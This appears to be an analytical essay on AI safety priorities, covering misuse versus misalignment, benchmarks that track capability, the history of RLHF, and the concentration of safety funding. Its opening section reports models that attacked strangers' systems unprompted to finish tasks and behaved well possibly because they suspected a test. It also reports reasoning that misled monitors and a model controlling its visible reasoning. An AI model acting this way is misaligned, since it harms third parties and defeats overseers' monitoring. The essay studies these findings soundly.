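GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but mostly because it ran into obstacles such as not being able to open an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might well have delivered it. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are also ambiguous, because these models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved well for that reason.

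Some of the tools that companies built against misuse could still help here. A classifier that blocks malicious code can do so whether a criminal asked for the code or the model wrote it on its own initiative, and AISI notes that OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of what Astra did. But a customer testing the security of its own servers wants the agent to hack them, and a classifier can't tell permitted from forbidden hacking without information about which computers the customer owns.

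Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made the attack sound acceptable. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

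### The case for working on misuse

Companies may still be right to spend so much effort on misuse. Criminals and hostile governments already exist, so the case for preventing misuse depends on whether AI systems would help them much, not on a theory about what goals future systems will have.

In hacking, they probably would. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "critical" level of cyber capability after the model found, among other things, a way to take over a computer whose browser opened a particular file. AISI later tested models on a simulated company network, built with the security firm SpecterOps, that had strong defences and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the most protected part in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.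 A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Real attacks would be harder in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an important network security feature, and no human defenders were watching. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still told organisations to review their risk assessments. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which would be the most useful thing to know about misuse.

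The evidence is less direct for chemistry and biology. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, summarised two years of testing. AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise have done. This is worrying, although laboratory skills are only part of what someone needs to make a weapon.

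Safeguards were also improving. AISI's expert testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but a later generation of models took them several hours, about 40 times as long. They still found some weakness in every system they tested. For catastrophic misuse, the time an expert needs is probably a more useful measure than the share of requests refused, because it helps indicate who could bypass the safeguards.

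Refusals do less good if an attacker can use another model. AISI reported on its blog that, in a 2026 comparison, two leading models whose weights anyone can download were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. People who download a model can run it without the company's classifiers, so strict refusals on the best closed models may only give defenders a few months to prepare. That time is valuable if they use it to fix their software, but such a short delay weakens the case for focusing on refusals and neglecting everything else.

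The hacking results are a reason to study misalignment as well as misuse, because a model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous whether a criminal or the model itself chooses the target. OpenAI lists malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm, and says it needs safeguards against both.

Observed behaviour was a better reason to prioritise misuse before the incidents of summer 2026. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Since the incidents, anyone who still wants to prioritise misuse needs to argue that it would do more damage, or that additional work would do more to prevent it.

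### Product safety under another name

Some people in the AI safety community accept that work on refusals is useful but object to counting it as progress on misaligned AI. They think researchers come to this work through a series of reasonable steps. A researcher worries that very capable systems will pursue their own aims, decides that learning to align today's models is the best preparation, and ends up testing and monitoring chatbots for problems that would upset customers. Any company selling a chatbot would have to pay for this work anyway, but the researcher and the donors who fund it may still describe it as preventing catastrophe.

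This objection is strong for brand safety. A model that never insults anyone could still deceive its developers, and a company has good reason to fix the insults without a donor's help. The objection is weaker for catastrophic misuse, because the company would suffer only a small part of the harm if someone used its model to make a weapon. It may therefore do too little to prevent this misuse, even if it spends a lot on refusals.

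The critics also object to reading too much into tests of misalignment. A model that does something alarming in an artificial scenario may have followed unclear instructions badly rather than pursued a lasting aim of its own. AISI's results allow for this interpretation, and Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's "motivations" were probably just to complete its assigned task. But an agent that attacks strangers to finish its task is still dangerous, and a refusal benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

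Product work helps with misaligned systems only if good behaviour in ordinary requests carries over to long tasks with nobody watching. Mythos 5 is evidence that it may not. The rate of attacks fell from 60% to 1% or less in Anthropic's later models, which may be evidence that companies can fix this within months. But those models often suspected they were being tested, so AISI can't yet tell how much of the improvement would remain if they didn't.

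## Safety research that also makes AI systems more useful

A company can justify some kinds of research, such as work on refusals, as both safety and product development. Suppose two safety projects would each cost a company $10 million. The first would only reduce risk, which the company values at $9 million, so the company turns it down. The second would reduce risk by an amount the company values at $6 million and bring in $5 million from customers, so the company funds it. The company has chosen the project that does less for safety, even though nobody in this example is dishonest or indifferent to safety.

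Researchers can also get staff and computing power more easily for safety projects that make AI systems more useful, because product teams have a reason to lend theirs. The obvious example is research on human feedback, which made up 39% of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted.

Researchers who avoid safety work that also makes AI more capable can lose credit and funding. Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment in Prague, gave an example in a comment on *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo. In early 2023, Kulveit's group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. The group published none of these ideas because they would have made AI more capable, and it continued with theoretical work. Kulveit says the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping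 people and raising money, although its funding has since improved. The group might have struggled anyway, but it's hard to see how funders could reward it for ideas it didn't publish.

Researchers and companies can also benefit from labelling their work "safety". In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues suggest that researchers present capability work as safety work to appeal to grant-makers, and that companies do it to look responsible. They add that people tend to count anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety research. They measured whether safety benchmarks make this possible, but not how often any of it happens.

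### Comparing safety scores with capability

If more capable models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can announce progress on safety whenever it trains a bigger model. Ren and colleagues tested for this correlation in four steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
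2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where the z's are its rescaled scores and the w's are the weights. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models.
3. They scored the models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
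4. They ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

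For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good replies in a conversation | 0.79 |
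| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving replies that users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
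| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them in work on scalable oversight, which tries to help people supervise AI systems whose answers they can't easily check.

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with general capability. More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge, but they didn't behave better in the adventure games and they flattered users more. Scores correlated with training compute in mostly the same way as with capability, so a company could improve its results on many of these tests just by spending more on training.

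The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose one model always answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another always answers with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and lower is better. The more accurate model therefore looks better calibrated when it isn't. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of over 0.95 between accuracy and calibration measured by the Brier score. With a metric that removes the effect of accuracy, the correlation was only 0.20.

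They also give an example of a company using the wrong test. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, contains ambiguous questions that can elicit stereotyped answers and clear questions that mainly test reading. Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety, although scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability and the benchmark's creators had presented them only as a point of comparison.

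### What a high correlation means

Truthfulness matters even if it closely tracks capability, because a model that gives false medical advice can hurt people. But Ren and colleagues argue that if models will become more truthful anyway as companies make them more capable, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that get worse with capability, such as models having knowledge useful for weapons.

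This is a sensible starting point, but the conclusion doesn't always follow. A correlation between rankings doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. If the least capable model gives false answers 20% of the time and the most capable one 10%, the correlation could be a perfect 1 even though a tenth of the best model's answers are false. Companies that can afford the most capable models may also do the most safety work, which would explain some of the correlation.

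Researchers can also improve a safety property, such as truthfulness, without making the model bigger. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA before and after this kind of training. Afterwards it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, although the smallest version got slightly worse. Comparing methods on the same model separates gains in safety from the effects of scale fairly well. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that researchers tend to stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular.

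A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. The low figures are also imprecise. If we treat the 26 models as independent, a measured correlation of 0.33 could easily reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. For a measured 0.81, the range is about 0.6 to 0.9, so the finding that some benchmarks closely track capability is much more secure.

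Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that alignment theory, in which researchers work back from possible future dangers to research problems, is a counterproductive guide for the field. Their evidence for this is weaker. They show that tests of user preference largely measure capability, but people who worry about deceptive alignment never thought that pleasing users would prevent it, and none of the benchmarks tests whether a model is hiding its aims.

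### Tests on newer models

Later studies support the view that some kinds of safety don't improve automatically with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities such as hacking, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's Chatbot Arena rating. The study used this rating as a measure of capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had examined it as a measure of alignment. This difference lends some support to their complaint that capability and alignment are easily confused.

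*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models did better at ordinary retail tasks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, where avoidance had a correlation of −0.44 with capability.

They also found that such correlations can change greatly with the scoring method and the number of models tested. In one of their benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each agent behaved unsafely. When they scored models by the share of harmless records judged correctly, the correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.16. It rose to 0.71 when they averaged this share with the share of unsafe records judged correctly, using the same models and answers. The 0.16 correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. Two safety benchmarks also appeared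 to trade off among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18.

R-Judge also shows that a benchmark can have flaws that its correlation with capabilities doesn't reveal. Its official score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues evaluated on it.

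*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare safety benchmarks whose scores didn't track capability. Scores on three jailbreak tests correlated with one another, but many of the other benchmarks had very low correlations with each other, so these benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. A company could still choose whichever of them makes its model look best.

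### How human feedback became part of the product

RLHF is the most important case of a safety method that also made AI systems more useful. OpenAI's alignment team used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, and often failed to do what users asked. The team hired about 40 contractors and first trained the model to imitate replies they had written, which is called supervised learning. The contractors then ranked different replies to the same request. From these rankings the team trained a second model to give each reply a score r, such that

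probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards higher-scoring replies, whether raters liked them for being honest or for telling a better story. Safety and usefulness could also conflict, for example when a user asked for something harmful. During training, the team put helpfulness first because doing otherwise required difficult decisions, which it left to later work. In the final evaluation, the team told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

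InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in ways that mattered to both customers and safety researchers. Contractors comparing the largest version of each model preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only information from the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but were not significantly less biased.

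Ngo, who worked at DeepMind before OpenAI, thinks the safety arguments for this kind of work mainly ended up helping the product. He says alignment researchers at OpenAI originally saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to build larger language models, partly because he argued that alignment research needed them. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. OpenAI also built WebGPT, which could browse the web. A researcher from that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo remembers WebGPT's developer John Schulman arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, which persuaded several alignment researchers to join.

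Senior researchers at DeepMind doubted that language models were the way to human-level AI until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI, where he had worked on human feedback. In 2020 Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research. Its CEO, Demis Hassabis, has said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", and Ngo considers the work important for Google's Gemini.

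Anthropic's first paper proposed using a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic was creating a capable assistant in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. That assistant became the predecessor of Claude. He sees the same problem in current attempts to automate alignment research, because a model that is good at alignment research will probably also be good at making AI more capable.

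### What the record shows about motives

The published papers show that people working on alignment helped develop language models and RLHF at all three companies and gave safety reasons for doing so. The remarks by Amodei and Hassabis come from published books. Other parts of the story, including the argument for WebGPT, depend on Ngo's memory or on what colleagues told him.

Ngo infers that many of these researchers were rationalising. He thinks they wanted influence, money, prestige or just the feeling that their work mattered, and accepted whichever arguments let them pursue those things. He includes himself, and says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. But he admits that it's hard to know why any particular person accepted an argument.

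One of his arguments is that alignment researchers at all three companies first built larger language models and then applied RLHF, even though some had claimed that language models were safer than systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning. He takes their enthusiasm for RLHF as significant evidence that the claim was insincere. However, someone who sincerely thought that language models were safer, and that a little reinforcement learning would make them obey people, would have done the same. The kind of selection Wentworth describes could also produce this pattern without self-deception, if companies hired and promoted people who already believed in building larger models.

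In the comments, someone pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually very critical of this kind of alignment research, had praised an early OpenAI paper on training models to summarise with human feedback. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that researchers had to try this simple method before they could study its failures. Before 2017, many of them thought that training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. More ambitious methods such as debate also use human judgements, so they build on the same techniques.

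He doesn't think everything involving RLHF counts as alignment research. He wants each project to address an important failure, such as a model that has information but doesn't give it to users.

Christiano also argues that RLHF did little to speed up AI, because imitating good replies works nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF anyway. In a later footnote he made a "wild guess" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Oliver Habryka strongly disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. Neither man gave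 a calculation that could settle the disagreement.

Ngo tries to refute Christiano with a result from OpenAI. Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had been through supervised learning. If so, RLHF would have been worth more than a hundredfold increase in size, even compared with supervised learning, which Christiano considers nearly as good.

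Ouyang and colleagues report that the small model beat the original GPT-3, which had no training on the contractors' replies. They also trained a 175-billion-parameter model by supervised learning and used it as the baseline for comparing the others, which may explain the mistaken claim that the small model beat it.

The paper contains a better comparison for Ngo's purpose, in which the full-size InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. That advantage is substantial, so "nearly as well" seems to overstate how well supervised learning did, at least in this experiment. The comparison isn't quite fair, because InstructGPT had the supervised training plus many more human judgements. Ngo also reports that a colleague suspected the model had learned the tastes of its particular raters, but contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT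 at about the same rate. These results don't show how many people would have used a ChatGPT trained only by imitation.

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang", in which people would underestimate language models for longer and progress would be slower at first, then more abrupt. Ngo replies that people in AI safety used this argument for whatever they wanted to speed up, and that if they speed up everything, nothing will be left to slow progress later. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and finds most of Christiano's case convincing, agrees that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect.

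### Methods that companies adopt

The best argument for safety research that also makes AI systems more useful is that a safety method protects nobody if companies don't use it. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some standard language tasks, an effect they call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced this effect by mixing some of the model's original training into RLHF. This improved the product and gave companies less reason to skip the safety training.

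In the comments on Ngo's essay, Marks argues that alignment research will inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures. He also thinks today's models would do much more damage if they didn't usually refrain from it, and that researchers deserve some credit for this. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of them to luck.

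Another commenter replied that companies will eventually fix obvious, commercially important problems themselves, so fixing them sooner mostly brings forward the next generation of models and leaves less time for problems that are harder to see. This seems right for faults that annoy customers. It is less convincing for faults that are serious enough to kill people but so subtle that a company might release a model without fixing them.

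Some safety research needs capable models, including work on how models behave when they recognise a test. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous and researchers can study deception directly. However, this is mainly a reason to give safety researchers access to the most capable existing models. It justifies building more capable ones only if researchers have little left to learn from current models, or if somebody else is about to build more capable ones anyway.

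Marks thinks that speeding up one's favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He also says that people who aren't mainly motivated by safety can often do the alignment work that goes into products. In those cases, a safety researcher who takes the job may add little, even if the work is valuable.

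## Philanthropic funding concentrated in a few donors

Donors don't sell AI products, so they can pay for safety research that would never earn a company money. But a few rich people supply most of the donations, and one organisation, Coefficient Giving, directs more than half of them. If its staff misjudge which failures matter, the other donors may not have enough money to fund the neglected research.

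### Who gives, and how much

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (mostly recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year.

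Several other funders depend on a handful of donors. Longview Philanthropy advises rich people on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 has also run them for Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

The amounts below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as it stood on 1 November. Manifund is itself a small grant-maker, and it says many of the figures are best guesses.

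| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Share | Expected in 2026 ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| SFF | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
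| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

The table leaves out governments, companies' own research budgets and some smaller donors, such as the Future of Life Institute, which listed $7 million of grants for 2025.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. It is 10,000 if one funder supplies everything and close to zero if there are very many small ones. For 2025 it comes to

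72.2² + 10.6² + 6.2² + 5.3² + 2.6² + 1.8² + 1.1² + 0.2² ≈ 5,400

The field's concentration index was slightly above 5,000, the value for two funders of equal size. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The forecasts for 2026 give an index of about 3,300, roughly the value for three equal funders.

Some money appears in the table twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, is passing about $2 million to Lightcone Commons. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, funds its grants partly with Coefficient's money. But even if Coefficient paid for all of BlueDot's grants, the double counting would come to only about $16 million in 2026.

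The same donors also give through several funders. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round at Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn offered it $10 million if others matched that amount. Counting each dollar once and grouping the money by donor raises the index to about 3,500.

| Calculation | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
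| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 5,400 |
| 2025, with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million | 69% | 5,000 |
| 2026 forecast, Manifund's figures | 54% | 3,300 |
| 2026 forecast, money counted once and grouped by donor | 56% | 3,500 |
| 2026 forecast, Manifund's figures without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 4,200 |

The last row matters because the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by November the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI safety grants. The grouped figure is probably a little too high because it treats all of Coefficient Giving's money as Moskovitz and Tuna's. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors provided over $200 million of its giving that year, though this covers all its causes, including global health.

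The choice of research topics depends more on who picks the grants than on whose money it is. SFF's own evaluators recommend how to spend Moskovitz's $29 million, so Coefficient has less influence over that money than the grouped figure suggests. But some funders rely on the same people. Lowe Lundin runs the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund and also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. The index treats all these funders as independent.

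A research group can have several funders and still depend on one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* thanks five "principal supporters" for commitments made in 2025. A grant record copied by Longterm Wiki (2026) shows a three-year, $28.7 million grant from Coefficient. If FAR.AI's total includes all of that grant, the other four supporters committed only a small share of the money.

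### What Open Philanthropy asked researchers to study

Open Philanthropy wanted to influence what researchers work on. *New roles on my team*, a recruitment post for its technical safety team, said the team aimed to work out which research areas could most reduce catastrophic risk and build them up with grants.

In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It was especially concerned about misalignment. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites, and told applicants it would set a high bar for three others.

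The favoured research areas included experiments on deceptive alignment and tests of whether monitoring would stop a model trying to sabotage its developer. Proposals had to meet a high standard in three areas: new kinds of AI that are easier to understand, conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI, and completely new approaches to aligning systems much more capable than people.

The funder's theory of harm also affected what it wanted within each area. In its guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) was less interested in deliberate jailbreaks than in inputs that accidentally lead an agent to competently pursue a harmful goal. It expected incompetent mistakes to become rarer anyway as models improved. The funder was therefore steering researchers away from the refusal problems that companies already had commercial reasons to solve, and towards something like the unrequested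 attacks that AISI later observed in Astra.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for its caution about the three unpopular areas. It thought they had attracted more interest than their record of progress justified, and it admitted that it might "lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". It said the whole list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to rank what mattered most.

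The second reason can matter a lot. Suppose one in 20 proposals for a completely new approach would produce something worth 30, and the rest would produce nothing. A funder that can't tell them apart gets an average of 1.5 per grant, slightly less than the 1.6 it would get from ordinary experiments with an 80% chance of producing something worth 2. But if an expert could choose proposals with a one-in-five chance of success, the new approaches would average 6 per grant. The funder would be right to avoid them with its current staff, but the field would gain a lot if the funder hired someone who could judge them. However, the expert might find that hardly any of the proposals would work.

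The funder also wanted results it could check from theoretical work. It wanted theorists to test their ideas in experiments, first on simple models and then on real language models. Anyone proposing a completely new approach needed a strong record in a difficult field and a way to get real-world feedback. The funder offered to consider grants of three to six months for developing such ideas into full proposals, but a newcomer with an unusual idea would still have struggled to qualify.

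Open Philanthropy also warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its main concerns. This gave researchers a reason to present their work as relevant to those concerns, and perhaps to change the work itself. In Project Tailwind, its 2026 programme for founders of new safety organisations, Coefficient automatically rejects ideas unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so someone who wants to start an institute on deskilling needs another donor.

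It is harder to find out how applicants respond when a funder's wishes are unclear. One critic wrote in an online discussion that some people were doing research they didn't expect to matter because the jobs were there, and claimed to have met two who had burned out as a result. The critic also argued that a funder this large can lead other donors to think technical research already has enough money. Another commenter replied that the field is simply small and has few exciting projects to fund. A survey of applicants, including unsuccessful ones, would be much better evidence than either person's comments.

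### The analysis of 2024 grants

*Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* (2024) tries to measure Open Philanthropy's priorities by grouping its publicly listed grants for risks from advanced AI into research areas, leaving out policy grants. The analyst spent a few hours going through the list and usually classified grants by name alone.

Technical safety grants recorded for 2024 totaled $28 million, 68% of which went to evaluations and benchmarks. Spending on everything else had fallen sharply.

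| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

Most of the evaluation grants were related to a call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. After the funder issued the call, benchmarks dominated its recorded grants. This is good evidence that a call for proposals can change what a funder supports. It doesn't show how many researchers changed topic, since some may have been planning to build benchmarks anyway.

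The analyst worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them, or even prompting a response. That worry is fair if companies ignore the results, but OpenAI limited access to Astra because of its hacking ability, so evaluations can sometimes change what a company does.

The 68% is an unreliable estimate of evaluations' share of everything Open Philanthropy funded in 2024, because the public list of grants was incomplete and the analyst acknowledged errors in sorting them. Coefficient now puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million, six times the $28 million in the analysis, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the larger one includes security and fieldbuilding. The recorded evaluation grants, about $19 million, are 11% of $168 million. The true share would be higher if some of the unrecorded grants were also for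 evaluations.

Other technical grants could also have fallen without any loss of interest from the funder. Peter Favaloro, who worked on these grants at Open Philanthropy, said that the team had too few people to assess them and had trouble hiring more. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. The staff shortage might also help explain the funding for benchmarks, because a small team can compare a hundred similar proposals more easily than a hundred unrelated ones.

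### Larger grants from 2025 onwards

Open Philanthropy's stated priorities later put less emphasis on evaluations. Only three of the 21 areas in its 2025 call were mainly about evaluations or benchmarks, although it also had a separate call for better tests of what AI systems can do.

By 2026, single grants were larger than all the technical funding in the 2024 analysis. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for its work on controlling models that might be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks. It also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians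 to work on AI safety.

Coefficient chose these examples for a public announcement, so they aren't a fair sample of its grants. But they are large enough to make evaluations look much less dominant than in 2024. Manifund also notes that Coefficient's public database omits the Resolution and Redwood grants. Repeating the 2024 analysis with that database today could therefore be very misleading.

The grant for mathematicians suggests that the funder has become more willing to support theory. It approved the money 12 days after its first conversation about the project. However, Irving, Tsimerman and Redwood's researchers were all well known before they received these grants. A funder that can't judge an unusual idea can still rely on the proposer's reputation, but this doesn't help unknown researchers with good ideas.

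A staff shortage gives Coefficient a practical reason to make grants like these. It says staff time is its main constraint on doing more good. Manifund counts 43 people working on grants in Coefficient's AI-focused teams, so $1 billion a year works out at about $23 million per person. To make grants faster, Coefficient has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It has also encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries.

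Coefficient is hurrying mainly because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years and because it wants organisations to grow now so that they can use new donations well later. Both reasons make sense, but expanding the groups that already do well could also entrench the topics they work on. Like the most productive researchers in Holman and Bruner's simulation, some of Coefficient's strongest grantees owe part of their strength to earlier funding, in this case from Coefficient.

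Smaller funders cover some of the gaps that critics have identified. Schmidt Sciences and several partners, including Google DeepMind, offered up to $10 million in 2026 for research on interactions between AI systems, a topic on which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose focus areas include AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. Macroscopic works on misuse and cooperation between advanced AI systems. But the call for research on interactions offered at most about 0.5% of what Manifund expects donors to give in 2026, so these gaps may still be large.

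### Donors who have invested in AI companies

Many of these donors have also invested in an AI company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive, who funds Schmidt Sciences) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic). Coefficient, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences supplied about 85% of the 2025 donations in Manifund's table. Anthropic's early investors therefore overlap closely with the main donors to independent safety research, though they may no longer own their shares.

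Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit vehicle, so they shouldn't personally profit if the shares rise. Their charitable giving could still benefit, which leaves a weaker conflict of interest. Social media claims about the stake's value are unverified.

Coefficient has a stricter rule for the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in as part of its grant-making. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient says this keeps its funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect. It expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

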